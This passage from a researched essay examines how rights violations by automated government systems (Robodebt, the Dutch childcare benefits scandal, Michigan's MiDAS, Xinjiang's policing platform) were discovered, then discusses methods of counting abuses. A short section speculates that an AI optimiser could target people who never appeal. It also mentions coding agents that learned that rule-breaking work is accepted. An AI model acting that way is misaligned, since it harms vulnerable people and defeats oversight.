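A second set of questions could cover refusal and appeal. When an official or an AI system last made a decision about you, could you have said no? Did you appeal to a person who had the power to change it? What happened to you afterwards? Someone can be very satisfied with an automated benefits office and not know how to challenge its decisions. Her answers would be evidence about people's power to correct their government, which her satisfaction score doesn't measure. The last question is needed because few appeals could mean either that people are content or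 that they have given up.

Surveys should also ask whether people are afraid to say what they think, although fear distorts answers to this question more than most. Tannenberg cites a study of Ethiopia in which people who believed that the state had ordered the survey were less likely to say that they feared speaking about politics. If 30% of people admit to being afraid, a government has a serious problem, but if only 2% do, people may be free or too terrified to admit their fear. A list experiment with a placebo can help distinguish between these possibilities, as can asking respondents at the end who they think sent the interviewer.

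## How were rights violations by automated government systems discovered?

Between 2016 and 2019, people on benefits in Australia kept challenging debts that a government computer had calculated. A tribunal often ruled in their favour, but the government went on calculating debts in the same way. A survey question about appeals would have revealed this pattern. The Australian scheme is one of four well-documented cases in which a government used an automated system to violate people's rights on a large scale. The others come from the Netherlands, the American state of Michigan and the Chinese region of Xinjiang.

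### Australia's Robodebt

Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earn each fortnight. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023; overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023) explains how the government replaced those earnings with an estimate. Its system compared the income people declared with yearly figures from the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the system divided the tax office figure evenly across the fortnights and charged the person for any benefit above what that income would have allowed.

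Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of a year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The system spreads her earnings over all 26 fortnights and assumes she earned A$500 in each. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid by A$200 each fortnight. She gets a bill for A$2,600, plus a 10% penalty, although she owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings, but many people claim benefits because their earnings have stopped.

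According to a summary by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, the department in charge found in 2014, before the scheme started, that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from those staff calculated by hand.

Ministers were watching how much the scheme saved. The 2015 budget package that included it promised A$1.7 billion in savings over five years, and wrong debts counted towards that target as well as correct ones. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, and it left its compliance staff's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

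Under Robodebt, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The judge also referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts. Although the scheme was meant to save money, Eureka Street's *Robodebt* reports that it cost the government A$565.2 million.

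The press exposed the harm early. By January 2017, newspapers and social media were full of accounts of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and one report described a young man's suicide. The government responded by attacking its critics and took almost three more years to stop.

The ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could have ended the scheme in 2017. Officials first withheld from him the 2014 legal advice against averaging, then handed it over with a false explanation. His report concluded that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers cited it against critics for the next two years. In March 2019 he removed a section on legality from a second report after the department's head objected to it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, published in March 2026, found that one official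 had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading the ombudsman, and another by misleading a second department in 2015. The commission referred neither official for prosecution, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal court.

Terry Carney, a law professor and member of the tribunal that heard appeals, had already ruled in March 2017 that averaging was unlawful, and he ruled the same way four more times that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the tribunal doubted averaged debts in 431 cases and accepted them in 114. But the tribunal heard first appeals in private and did not publish the results. Contesting these defeats at the next level would have made the rulings public, so the department corrected the individual debts and kept using averaging.

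The government did not renew Carney's appointment that September, though the Royal Commission did not find enough evidence that the decision was meant to avoid scrutiny. He was then free to criticise the scheme in public. An article he published in 2018 helped persuade worried civil servants to ask a law firm for advice. The firm advised in a draft that the law did not permit averaging. The department paid the bill but never asked for a final version.

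In 2019, two women sued in the Federal Court, which finally forced the government to address whether the debts were lawful. Five days after Madeleine Masterton filed the first case, the department recalculated her debt. It later reduced the debt to nil, hoping to end the case without a ruling. The second case, brought by Deanna Amato, ended in November, when the court declared that averaged income could not prove a debt. By then, the government's chief legal adviser had given it the same advice.

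The government refunded most of the money and paid a further A$112 million in a 2021 settlement. The Royal Commission then uncovered documents the victims' lawyers had never seen, which led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million. The court approved it in June 2026. According to SBS, about 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office treated entitlement to childcare benefit as all or nothing when it decided whether parents had to pay it back. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that the office sometimes demanded full repayment over the smallest mistake. Software helped choose whom to investigate, but officials and their harsh reading of the law caused most of the harm. A risk model scored applications, and staff checked the highest-scoring ones. In 2020, the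 Dutch data protection authority found that the office had used nationality as one of the model's indicators, which was unlawful and discriminatory. It fined the office €2.75 million the following year.

Amnesty International reported in 2021 that managers had to show that fighting fraud paid for itself, so they tracked how much money it brought in. As in Australia, the total included money collected from people who owed nothing.

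The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents between 2004 and 2019. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whose debt grew from €30,000 to €170,000 and whose two daughters went into care. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, though that total does not show how many would have stayed at home without the scandal.

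Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran a childminding agency, was the first person to see a pattern. In 2014 the tax office stopped the benefits of many of the agency's clients at once. The national ombudsman criticised the office's treatment of these families in 2017, and from 2018 two members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws uncovered how many others it had treated the same way.

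Dutch courts made things worse. Parents who appealed usually lost, because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019. The Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) described what had happened, and the cabinet resigned the next month. A second inquiry, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), examined how it could have happened. It found that government, parliament and the judiciary had all failed and that the hunt for fraud had continued for years largely unnoticed, according to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was "blind to the people"* (2024).

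The Dutch state still cannot say exactly whom it harmed in the benefits scandal. *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, June 2026) reported that the finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. The newspaper NRC obtained that figure from seven people closely involved and from internal emails. At the standard €30,000 each, the payments come to €600 million.

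### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided whether unemployed people had claimed benefits fraudulently. Government Technology reports that it did so without human review from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, and that it reopened cases from as far back as 2007. The state's auditor found that many people never received notice of the accusation. According to Michigan Public (2016), anyone who did not contest the accusation within 30 days could lose wages or tax refunds worth up to four times the alleged fraud.

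The state bought the system to improve efficiency, reduce fraud and raise revenue, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Fraud findings rose sharply once it was running. An official who judged the system by the number of frauds caught would have thought it was succeeding, because the count included false accusations.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud. When the state reviewed 22,427 of them, it found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The state then began reviewing about 28,000 other findings in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of the 14,454 it had reviewed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The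 findings that involved staff were wrong much less often, but still almost half the time.

In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter and concluded that they had worked in weeks when they claimed to be out of work. Michigan had therefore made much the same mistake that Australia was about to make. (The agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so a few of the people it cleared may have been guilty.)

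The Ford School puts the number of people falsely accused at about 40,000. According to Bridge Michigan, Steve Gray, an advocate for claimants, exposed the system's flaws, and in 2019 the governor put him in charge of the agency that ran it. Lawyers sued in 2015. The following year the state auditor reported that only 8% of appealed fraud findings had been upheld. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The state's supreme court ruled in 2022 that victims could claim damages under the Michigan constitution, and they won a further $20 million in a settlement after waiting nearly nine years.

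### Xinjiang's policing platform

In the first three cases, officials broke the law or misread it while running a benefits system. In Xinjiang, mass detention was government policy, and software helped choose whom to detain. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) combines data about the region's inhabitants and flags those it classes as potentially threatening. Police investigate them and send some to "political education" camps, according to Human Rights Watch (2019).

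The organisation obtained a copy of the app that police use to communicate with the platform and spent about a year reverse-engineering it. It found that using too much electricity, avoiding the front door or seldom talking to neighbours could make someone a suspect. The rules were simple. For instance, if someone was driving a car registered to another person, the system flagged the driver for police to investigate.

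In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious, according to a leaked bulletin in the China Cables, which the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Police sent 15,683 of them to camps and put another 706 in criminal detention. The operators apparently counted these outcomes, but in public the government judged its campaign by the absence of terrorist attacks.

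Human Rights Watch reports that the campaign subjected 13 million Turkic Muslims to heightened repression. BuzzFeed News' *Here’s How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims* reports that more than a million people have passed through the camps. The platform did not lead to every detention, since police also used quotas, informers and their own lists.

The UN's human rights office, OHCHR (2022), reports that serious allegations about Xinjiang began to reach the UN in late 2017. They came largely from former detainees and from people abroad whose relatives had vanished. ISHR's *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report* recounts that the UN's human rights chief asked China for unrestricted access in September 2018 and had no progress to report three years later. Outsiders used satellite images instead, and by 2020 the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had identified more than 380 suspected detention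 sites. Another leak in 2022, the Xinjiang Police Files, included photographs of thousands of detainees.

OHCHR's assessment, published in August 2022, drew on 40 interviews and on Chinese laws, documents and statistics. It concluded that the detentions may amount to crimes against humanity. China replied that hostile forces had fabricated the evidence and that the camps were lawful training centres that taught job skills and prevented terrorism. It had announced in 2019 that all the "trainees" had graduated. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 not to debate the assessment. Nobody has compensated the detainees. In August 2024 OHCHR said that many of the problematic laws and policies remained in place.

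### What the official figures showed

Xinjiang's headline figures were excellent throughout, but less prominent official series were not.

| Official series for Xinjiang | Reported figures |
|---|---|
| GDP growth | 7.2% a year from 2014 to 2019 |
| Terrorist attacks | None after December 2016 |
| Births per 1,000 people | 15.88 in 2017, 8.14 in 2019 |
| Sterilisations per 100,000 people | 243 in 2018 (32 in China as a whole) |
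| Share of all arrests in China | 21% in 2017, with under 2% of the population |
| People sentenced by the courts | 99,326 in 2017 and 133,198 in 2018 |

The first two rows may be roughly true. Terrorists killed dozens of people in the region in 2014, and mass detention can suppress terrorism, as it suppressed murder in El Salvador. The growth figure is subject to the usual doubts about provincial GDP, but the economy could have grown while the camps operated.

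OHCHR took the figures on births and sterilisations from Chinese yearbooks. Births per 1,000 people in Xinjiang fell by almost half in two years, compared with about a sixth nationally. In a region of some 25 million people, that meant nearly 200,000 fewer births a year. China attributes the fall to later marriage, less religious extremism and family planning limits that it began enforcing equally on all ethnic groups in 2017. Stricter enforcement would explain much of the fall, but the witnesses described that enforcement as coercive.

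A grave violation can therefore show up in an aggregate indicator, but someone reading only the birth rate would not have recognised it. Birth rates also fall in prosperous, free societies, and fewer births even raise GDP per person. The fall became alarming once readers knew about the camps and could look up the sterilisations. The yearbook with the 2018 births appeared in 2019, well after the first allegations, so its figures supported the witnesses' accounts but were not the first sign of the violations.

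The arrest figures gave an earlier signal and were harder to explain away. Chinese Human Rights Defenders, an activist network, calculated the 21% share from official data in July 2018. But most people in the camps had not been arrested or tried, so they were missing from both the arrest and sentencing figures. China kept publishing the region's birth rate, though by early 2021 the authorities had still not released the sentencing total for 2019.

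The effects of MiDAS may also have appeared in Michigan's statistics. The share of jobless people who qualified for benefits fell from 40% to 27% by 2019, according to federal data cited by Bridge Michigan. Gray thought the system's design had caused the drop, but the state had also tightened eligibility rules two years before introducing MiDAS, and the figure doesn't show how much each contributed.

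No headline indicator revealed the violations in any of the four cases. If each of Robodebt's 433,000 victims, about 1.7% of Australians, had become one point less satisfied with life, the national average would have fallen by 0.017 points. If a million detainees in China each became five points less satisfied, China's average would fall by less than 0.004 points. Stopping people's benefits does not directly change GDP or the American unemployment rate. The *World Happiness Report* placed the Netherlands among the six happiest countries every year from 2017 to 2020.

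### Who noticed, and who could stop it

In each case, someone who had suffered the harm, or a person they turned to for help, noticed it first. Stopping the system took much longer than noticing the harm.

| System | Began | Early public warning | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | December 2016, press reports | November 2019 |
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2004 | August 2017, ombudsman's report | 2019 |
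| MiDAS without human review | October 2013 | April 2015, lawsuit | August 2015 |
| Xinjiang platform | 2017 or earlier | February 2018, Human Rights Watch | No public sign that it has |

Appeal results gave the best numerical warning. The tribunal doubted the debt in 79% of the Australian cases that depended on averaging, and in Michigan 92% of appealed fraud findings did not stand. Either government would have struggled to defend its system for long if it had published these percentages every month. The same statistic would have been reassuring in the Netherlands, because the courts shared the tax office's mistake, and it would be useless in Xinjiang, where people in the camps had no court to appeal to. A high rate of successful appeals is therefore strong evidence of a problem, but a low rate may only mean that the judges are wrong or afraid.

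Ombudsmen did better when they started from complaints than when they relied on what departments told them. The Dutch ombudsman examined how the tax office had treated particular families. The Australian ombudsman accepted a department's assurance that its scheme was legal, and his report made the scheme harder to challenge.

Journalists and leakers could reach people whom no official body would help, but they could not order anyone to stop. Australian newspapers described Robodebt accurately, yet it continued for another three years. Satellite images revealed buildings and fences in Xinjiang without anyone's cooperation, and made it hard for China to deny that the sites existed. But the images could not show why anyone was inside, and this method could not have revealed an incorrect debt.

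The Australian government changed its position because of a court ruling, or the near certainty of one. The court cases came about partly by luck, since Masterton could have accepted her recalculated debt and Amato might never have found a lawyer willing to sue.

### The cases nobody found

We know about these four systems because somebody exposed them. If each harmful system has an 80% chance of exposure, we would expect about five in total, and if the chance is 20%, about 20. We can't determine from these cases which estimate is closer, because all four were exposed.

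Complaints, lawsuits and leaks look effective in these four histories because a history can be written only where at least one of them worked. Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan are democracies with free newspapers. Xinjiang had a large diaspora, and someone got police files out. A system that harmed isolated people under a government that kept its files secure might leave historians no evidence. The three democracies may also run more harmful systems than we know of, especially ones that take small amounts from people who never check.

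There is some reason to hope that very large abuses will be discovered. Detaining a million people takes buildings, guards, transport and paperwork, each of which makes the detention harder to keep secret. A wrong that consists only of a number in a database is much easier to hide.

### Which lessons carry over to capable AI?

These systems were crude. Robodebt divided one number by another, the Dutch model produced a risk score, and much of Xinjiang's platform consisted of if-then rules. A capable AI system of the kind some governments now want to use might never have issued the debts that averaging produced. It could have requested payslips from employers, applied the law to each fortnight and found the objections from the department's lawyers. People who expect AI to govern more fairly than civil servants can reasonably cite all four cases, because people designed these systems, ignored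 the warnings and, in Australia, hid the evidence.

Removing the averaging rule would not remove the incentives. Each benefits agency tracked a figure, either money recovered or frauds caught, that improved when the agency harmed someone. A better optimiser given the same target would make fewer mistakes that lowered its score, but it would not be penalised for mistakes that raised it. For example, it could learn which people never appeal and direct doubtful claims at them. In Australia, by contrast, the averaging rule hit confident and helpless people alike, and enough of the confident ones complained to attract wide newspaper coverage.

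Crude rules also leave evidence that is easy to use. Robodebt made the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times, so one court case could settle the law for everyone affected and one class action could compensate them. An AI system that judged each case separately and wrote a plausible reason for each decision might wrong just as many people without applying any single rule that a court could strike down. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Experts with that access would have quickly found Robodebt's income averaging, but they cannot read a large neural network in the same way. They would have to test its decisions on many invented claimants and look for patterns.

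AI could also make discovery easier. No official in Australia was systematically reading the tribunal's unpublished rulings for a common thread, and an AI system with access to them could have found 431 objections to the same calculation. Its usefulness would depend on whom it reported to. (How to protect complaints from the system they concern is a matter for a later section.)

If AI systems replaced government officials, the largest loss might be the insiders who question and record what their superiors do. Kristin Lumley, a middle-ranking official in the Australian social services department, had doubts about income averaging from early 2017. Her superiors refused her first request for outside legal advice. When the advice came in 2018 and nobody acted on it, she compiled a chronology and kept asking what had happened to the advice. She did not stop the scheme, but her records helped the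 Royal Commission reconstruct what her superiors had known. Some AI systems in her job might object more persistently than she did, but others might learn, as Vaid's coding agents did, that the people in charge accept work that breaks the rules.

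## Can rights violations be counted directly?

No headline indicator revealed Robodebt, the Dutch benefits scandal, MiDAS or the camps in Xinjiang, so an obvious response is to measure rights violations directly. Researchers do this by rating how governments behave, by estimating the number of victims from incomplete lists, and by comparing the number of deaths with the number normally expected. All of these methods work only if abuse leaves some trace, and a government that stops opposition before it starts may leave very little.

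### How a country gets its score

The Political Terror Scale, an academic project, has scored governments since the 1970s. Its coders read the annual human rights reports of Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the US State Department, and give each report a score from 1 to 5. At level 1 the rule of law is secure and torture is rare, and at level 5 terror extends to the whole population. The project's *Documentation* requires coders to treat every report as accurate and complete, and to choose the milder level when they hesitate between two. They also weigh wording, so "widespread" torture counts as worse than "reports" of torture.

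A Political Terror Scale score reflects the abuses that a monitoring organisation reported, which may not be all the abuses that occurred. The project's *Boundaries, Borders, and Front Lines* stresses that a score of 1 means only that the organisation reported no abuses. It also explains a rule that can leave abuses in one territory by another's authorities out of both territories' scores. If a monitor covers Morocco and Western Sahara in one report, abuses by Moroccan police in Western Sahara count towards Morocco's score. If the monitor writes a separate report on Western Sahara, coders leave those abuses out of Morocco's score and score Western Sahara only on the acts of Western Saharan authorities, so the abuses affect neither score.

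CIRIGHTS, another academic project, scores 25 rights separately. A country gets 0 points for widespread violations of a right, 2 for minor violations and 4 for none, so the maximum is 100. A government that tortured people on a large scale but respected the other 24 rights would score 96. Cross and colleagues' point about token weights applies here, although anyone can look up the separate score for torture. The scoring guide is public, and the University of Rhode Island's *2024 Global RIghts Project FAQs* (2024) say that outsiders should be able to replicate the results. Replication can catch careless coding but not violations missing from the reports on which the scores are based.

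V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy) surveys experts on each country instead of coding reports. Typically five or more experts per question rate matters such as censorship and whether officials follow the rules. A statistical model combines their answers into indices from 0 to 1, with a margin of uncertainty. In its 2026 release, V-Dem put liberal democracy in the United States at 0.57 for 2025 (with a range of 0.51 to 0.62), down from 0.75 the year before. This is the country's largest one-year fall in data that begin in 1789.

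Experts rate elections only in election years, so the American scores for 2025 still use ratings of the 2024 vote. If, between elections, a population lost the power to remove its government, this part of the index would not change until the next election.

### What happens when a source is cut

CIRIGHTS draws on the State Department's human rights reports to score nearly all the rights it covers, and in August 2025 the department published much shorter reports. The New Lines Institute's *2024 U.S. Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* says that the average country section shrank by a third, a figure it takes from an NPR analysis, and that El Salvador's shrank by 75%. The Bush Center's *What to Know About the State Department's New Human Rights Reports* (2025) notes that the report on Israel went from more than 22,000 words to fewer than 1,500. Freedom House (2025) lists prison conditions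 and the right to a fair trial among the subjects the department dropped. El Salvador's record is worst on those subjects, and Axios' *State Department releases scaled-back human rights reports* (2025) reports that the department found "no credible reports of significant human rights abuses" in El Salvador.

The cuts hardly changed the overall distribution of scores, so the global figures alone would not have revealed them. In the Political Terror Scale's *2024 PTS Release* (2024), 63 of 194 State Department reports received a score of 1, and a year later 65 of 198 did. Scores for individual countries did change. Between 2023 and 2024, Israel's score from the State Department improved from 4 to 3, while its score from Amnesty International worsened from 3 to 4 and its score from Human Rights Watch stayed at 4.

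Readers can spot such a divergence as long as several organisations investigate separately, but doing so is harder if those organisations lose access to one another's evidence. Amnesty International USA's *Rights Groups Raise Alarm Over Reports of State Department's Restriction* (February 2026) described reports that the State Department had told staff not to use certain civil society groups and media outlets as sources.

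The Human Rights Measurement Initiative gets its data from human rights researchers and lawyers rather than published reports. It asks them what governments are doing, and its data now cover 62 countries, one of its founders writes in Columbia Gorge News. This can capture violations missing from published reports, but only if the people it asks have met the victims or heard about them.

### Does better reporting make a country look worse?

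According to the main ratings, governments treated people about as badly in 2010 as in the late 1970s, even though democracy had spread. Fariss (2014) argues in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time* that the reports behind these ratings became stricter as monitors looked harder for abuse, looked in more places, and classified more acts as abuse.

The torture section of the State Department's human rights report on Guatemala had 329 words for 1981, 562 for 1991 and 3,669 for 2001. Coders rated torture as frequent in 1981, less frequent in 1991 and frequent again in 2001. Torture may have increased in the 1990s, but Guatemala's civil war ended in 1996, and coders could find many more incidents in a section more than six times as long.

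To separate conduct from reporting, Fariss assumes that every country has a true level of respect for people's physical safety each year, θ, which nobody observes directly. The chance that coders give it the worst rating on some question is

P(worst rating) = F(α − βθ), where F(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here α is how strict the standard is, β is how closely the rating follows real conditions, and θ is how well the government treats people. Suppose β is 1 and θ is 0. If α rises from −1 to 1 over twenty years, the chance of the worst rating rises from 27% to 73%, even though the government treats people exactly as before. If θ also rises by 2, the chance stays at 27%, and the rating doesn't show the real improvement.

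Earlier models kept α constant. Fariss lets it change every year for ratings based on annual reports, but holds it fixed for five records of extreme events such as genocide and mass killing. Researchers correct those records as new evidence appears, but nobody revises old annual reports, such as the State Department's for 1981. The version with a changing standard fits the data better and shows conditions worsening until the late 1970s and improving afterwards. The standard for political imprisonment did not drift, which makes sense because Amnesty International concentrated on political prisoners from the beginning.

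The political scientists David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov dispute the improvement, and Fariss has answered them at length. The model's weak point is its fixed set of events. If governments stop massacring their opponents and torture them instead, recorded massacres will fall, reports of torture will multiply, and the model will attribute much of the increase in reports to stricter monitors. Fariss considers the original ratings quite useful for comparing countries within one year, and that is probably the safest way to use them.

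An AI-run order might get a worse rating if it opened its prisons to inspectors than if it shut them out. The English police faced the same problem when more accurate recording raised the crime rate.

### Is democracy declining, or are the experts gloomier?

Ratings of democracy have prompted a similar argument. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng compared expert ratings with measures that need less judgement, such as how incumbents perform in elections. The expert ratings showed a global decline over the past decade, but the other measures showed little sign of one. Little and Meng say the difference may arise because experts have become more pessimistic, or because leaders are weakening democracy in subtler ways that the objective measures miss.

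V-Dem's researchers replied that they had tested for such pessimism, which they call a "bad-vibes bias", and found no evidence of it. They also argued that objective indicators contain hidden judgements. For example, someone counting how often incumbents lose has to decide whether to treat a president's handpicked successor as an incumbent.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their argument suggests. V-Dem's own figures show that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015, though more had declined than improved. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues try to combine the two approaches by using observable facts to predict what experts would say. This keeps the experts' mood out of the result, but the prediction still can't account for anything that leaves no observable evidence.

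Election results would be especially misleading in a society governed by AI. If ministers sign whatever AI systems draft, voters can replace one government after another without changing how the country is run, and every change will count as a success for democracy. An expert who talked to officials might notice that the new minister was signing the same drafts, so expert judgement seems worth the risk of bias for this purpose. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) describes the same trade-off for human governments.

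### How to count people who are on no list

Ratings show roughly how bad things are, but not how many people have suffered. Lists of victims give a minimum, and *capture-recapture* estimates how many victims the lists miss. Biologists developed this method to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and see how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose a church has a list of 200 people whom the state has made disappear, a legal aid group has a list of 150, and 30 names are on both. The church had recorded 30 of the group's 150 names, or 20%. If the church found the same share of all victims, its 200 names are 20% of the total:

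estimated total = 200 × 150 ÷ 30 = 1,000

The two lists together name 320 different people (200 + 150 − 30), so 680 victims are on neither.

Chance alone makes this figure uncertain by about 280 in either direction, because it depends on only 30 shared names. The figure is also too high if spelling differences hide other people who are on both lists. Five more such people would lower it to 857. The most serious problem is that the formula assumes the lists are independent, meaning that being on one makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. In every row of this table, the lists look the same and the formula gives 1,000.

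| How the lists came about | Actual total |
|---|---|
| Each organisation found victims independently | about 1,000 |
| The legal aid group copied 10 names from the church | about 1,400 |
| 15 families who had told the church saw no need to tell the legal aid group | about 730 |
| Another 1,000 people disappeared from a region that neither organisation could reach | about 2,000 |

In the second row, the group found only 140 names itself, 20 of them shared, which gives 200 × 140 ÷ 20 = 1,400. In the third row, it would otherwise have had 165 names, 45 of them shared, which gives 200 × 165 ÷ 45, or about 730.

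With three or more lists, statisticians can detect and correct some kinds of dependence between the lists by comparing how they overlap. But no number of lists will reveal people who have no chance of appearing on any of them, because those people leave no overlap to compare. If a government isolates its victims, most of them may be in this group.

The best-known dispute over this method concerns Peru, where the state fought the Maoist guerrillas of Shining Path from 1980 to 2000. A truth commission collected the names of about 24,000 people who had been killed or disappeared. A team led by Patrick Ball, founder of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, compared the commission's list with others. In 2003 it estimated that about 69,000 people had died, with a range of roughly 61,000 to 78,000. The team attributed 46% of the deaths to Shining Path and 30% to the state.

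Few of Shining Path's victims were on more than one list, because human rights groups had mainly recorded killings by the state. The team therefore had to estimate the guerrillas' victims indirectly, by combining them with those of other perpetrators. In *Capturing correctly* (2019), the economist Silvio Rendón reanalysed the data, estimated 48,000 deaths and found that the state had killed more people than Shining Path. Ball and the statistician Daniel Manrique-Vallier rejected Rendón's method. But when they and David Sulmont applied newer techniques and added a large government list, they estimated about 58,000 deaths, well below the original figure.

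The experts disagree about who did most of the killing, and their estimates differ by tens of thousands of deaths. Even the lowest estimate, however, is twice the number of names the commission collected. Capture-recapture can provide good evidence that many victims are missing from the record, even when their exact number remains in doubt. It can also estimate how many people are alive in secret detention, provided that at least two independent groups can collect names.

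### Deaths above the expected number

Estimates of *excess deaths* do not require a list of victims or even agreement about what killed them:

excess deaths = deaths registered − deaths expected

Researchers usually calculate the expected number from the same months of earlier years and adjust it for trends and for changes in the population's size and age.

Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in September 2017, and the government's official death toll was 64. Researchers at George Washington University (2018) found that the island had registered 16,608 deaths from September 2017 through February 2018. They calculated that about 13,630 people would have died in that period without the hurricane, so the excess was 2,975. The government then adopted that number as its official toll.

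The expected number of deaths depended heavily on how many people were left on the island. Many residents had fled, and a smaller population should have fewer deaths. Without adjusting for those who left, the researchers would have found only 1,191 excess deaths.

The method can also expose an authoritarian government. In December 2020, Russia's official count of Covid deaths was about 55,000, but the state statistical agency, which had kept publishing total deaths, reported that nearly 230,000 more people had died between January and November than in the same months of 2019. Deputy Prime Minister Tatyana Golikova then attributed more than 81% of the increase to the virus, which implied at least 186,000 Covid deaths.

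Excess deaths are still an aggregate indicator and have the same weaknesses as any other. In a country of 10 million people, about 80,000 might die in a normal year, give or take 1,600 depending on flu and heatwaves. If the government secretly detained 1% of the population and an extra 1% of the detainees died each year, those 1,000 deaths would fall within the normal variation. If AI also improved the hospitals enough to prevent 2% of deaths, annual deaths would fall by 600.

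Breaking the figures down by age and sex would help a great deal. If the detainees were all young men, and about 1,000 of the country's million young men die in a normal year, deaths in that group would double. But this works only if the registry includes deaths in custody, and it would still omit detainees who survive.

### When there is nothing to count

If people expect the state to punish protest, many will stay at home, and the state will then have few protesters to punish. Suppose 1,000 people have a grievance, and the share of them who protest is 100% minus the chance of punishment. (The numbers are invented.)

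| Chance of punishment | People who protest | People punished |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 90 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 |
| 99% | 10 | about 10 |

The mildest of these four countries has as many victims as one where protest is nearly always punished, and the harshest has the fewest. The number of protesters does distinguish the countries, but only if we already know that 1,000 people have a grievance, because 100 protesters in a contented country might be everyone with a grievance.

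*Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (Ritter and Conrad 2016) explains why repression is hard to study. Governments use curfews, surveillance and early arrests to stop protests from forming. When people censor themselves because they expect violence, researchers may observe neither protest nor repression, even though the government would readily use force. People who protest despite preventive repression are unusually determined, so officials may decide that more force is pointless and make concessions instead.

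To test this, Ritter and Conrad used rain as a source of changes in protest that the government had not caused. Fewer people march in a downpour, while police generally carry out orders whatever the weather. They combined daily rainfall with records of protest and repression in African provinces from 1990 to 2012 and American states from 1974 to 1995. More protest led to more repression where governments were unlikely to use preventive repression, but had no significant effect where they were likely to use it. A government that seldom responds to protests with violence may therefore be tolerant, or it may have already repressed most of its opponents.

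A ruler can also prevent protest by persuading people that they have nothing to protest about. *Informational Autocrats* (Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman, 2019) argues that many recent authoritarian rulers depend less on terror than on convincing the public that they are competent. They use propaganda, censor critics and buy the silence of well-informed people. Open violence would make them look less competent, so these rulers have a reason to keep it rare and hidden. Their countries would score better than old-fashioned dictatorships on a scale that counts killings and torture, although their citizens may be no more able to remove them.

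### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways for autocracies to hold power. Older autocracies relied on the threat of brute force, later ones relied on controlling information, and newer ones can use AI to monitor individuals, predict what they will do, and reward or punish them accordingly. The study tested whether this last method works, using Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition.

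One study counted 9,267 episodes of unrest in news reports from 2014 to 2020, including demands and threats as well as protests. When a locality had more unrest, its police bought more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

Because police buy AI where they expect trouble, comparing places with and without it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues therefore identified the weather in which unrest tends to break out, and tested whether the same weather produced less unrest where police already had more AI. A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI reduced the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. The same increase in AI and cameras combined reduced it by at least half, while cameras alone did not reduce it.

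AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect modern, well-run local government. The evidence is suggestive but not overwhelming. In the simplest analysis, the estimate for AI alone is significant only at the 10% level, though it reaches the 5% level when the model controls for population. AI was also not randomly assigned to places. Beraja and colleagues caution against concluding that China's political stability comes mainly from AI.

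Their use of weather also raises a doubt about Ritter and Conrad's method, since they point out that weather may affect how hard it is to mobilise the police. If rain keeps both police and protesters indoors, it does not isolate the effect of protest on repression.

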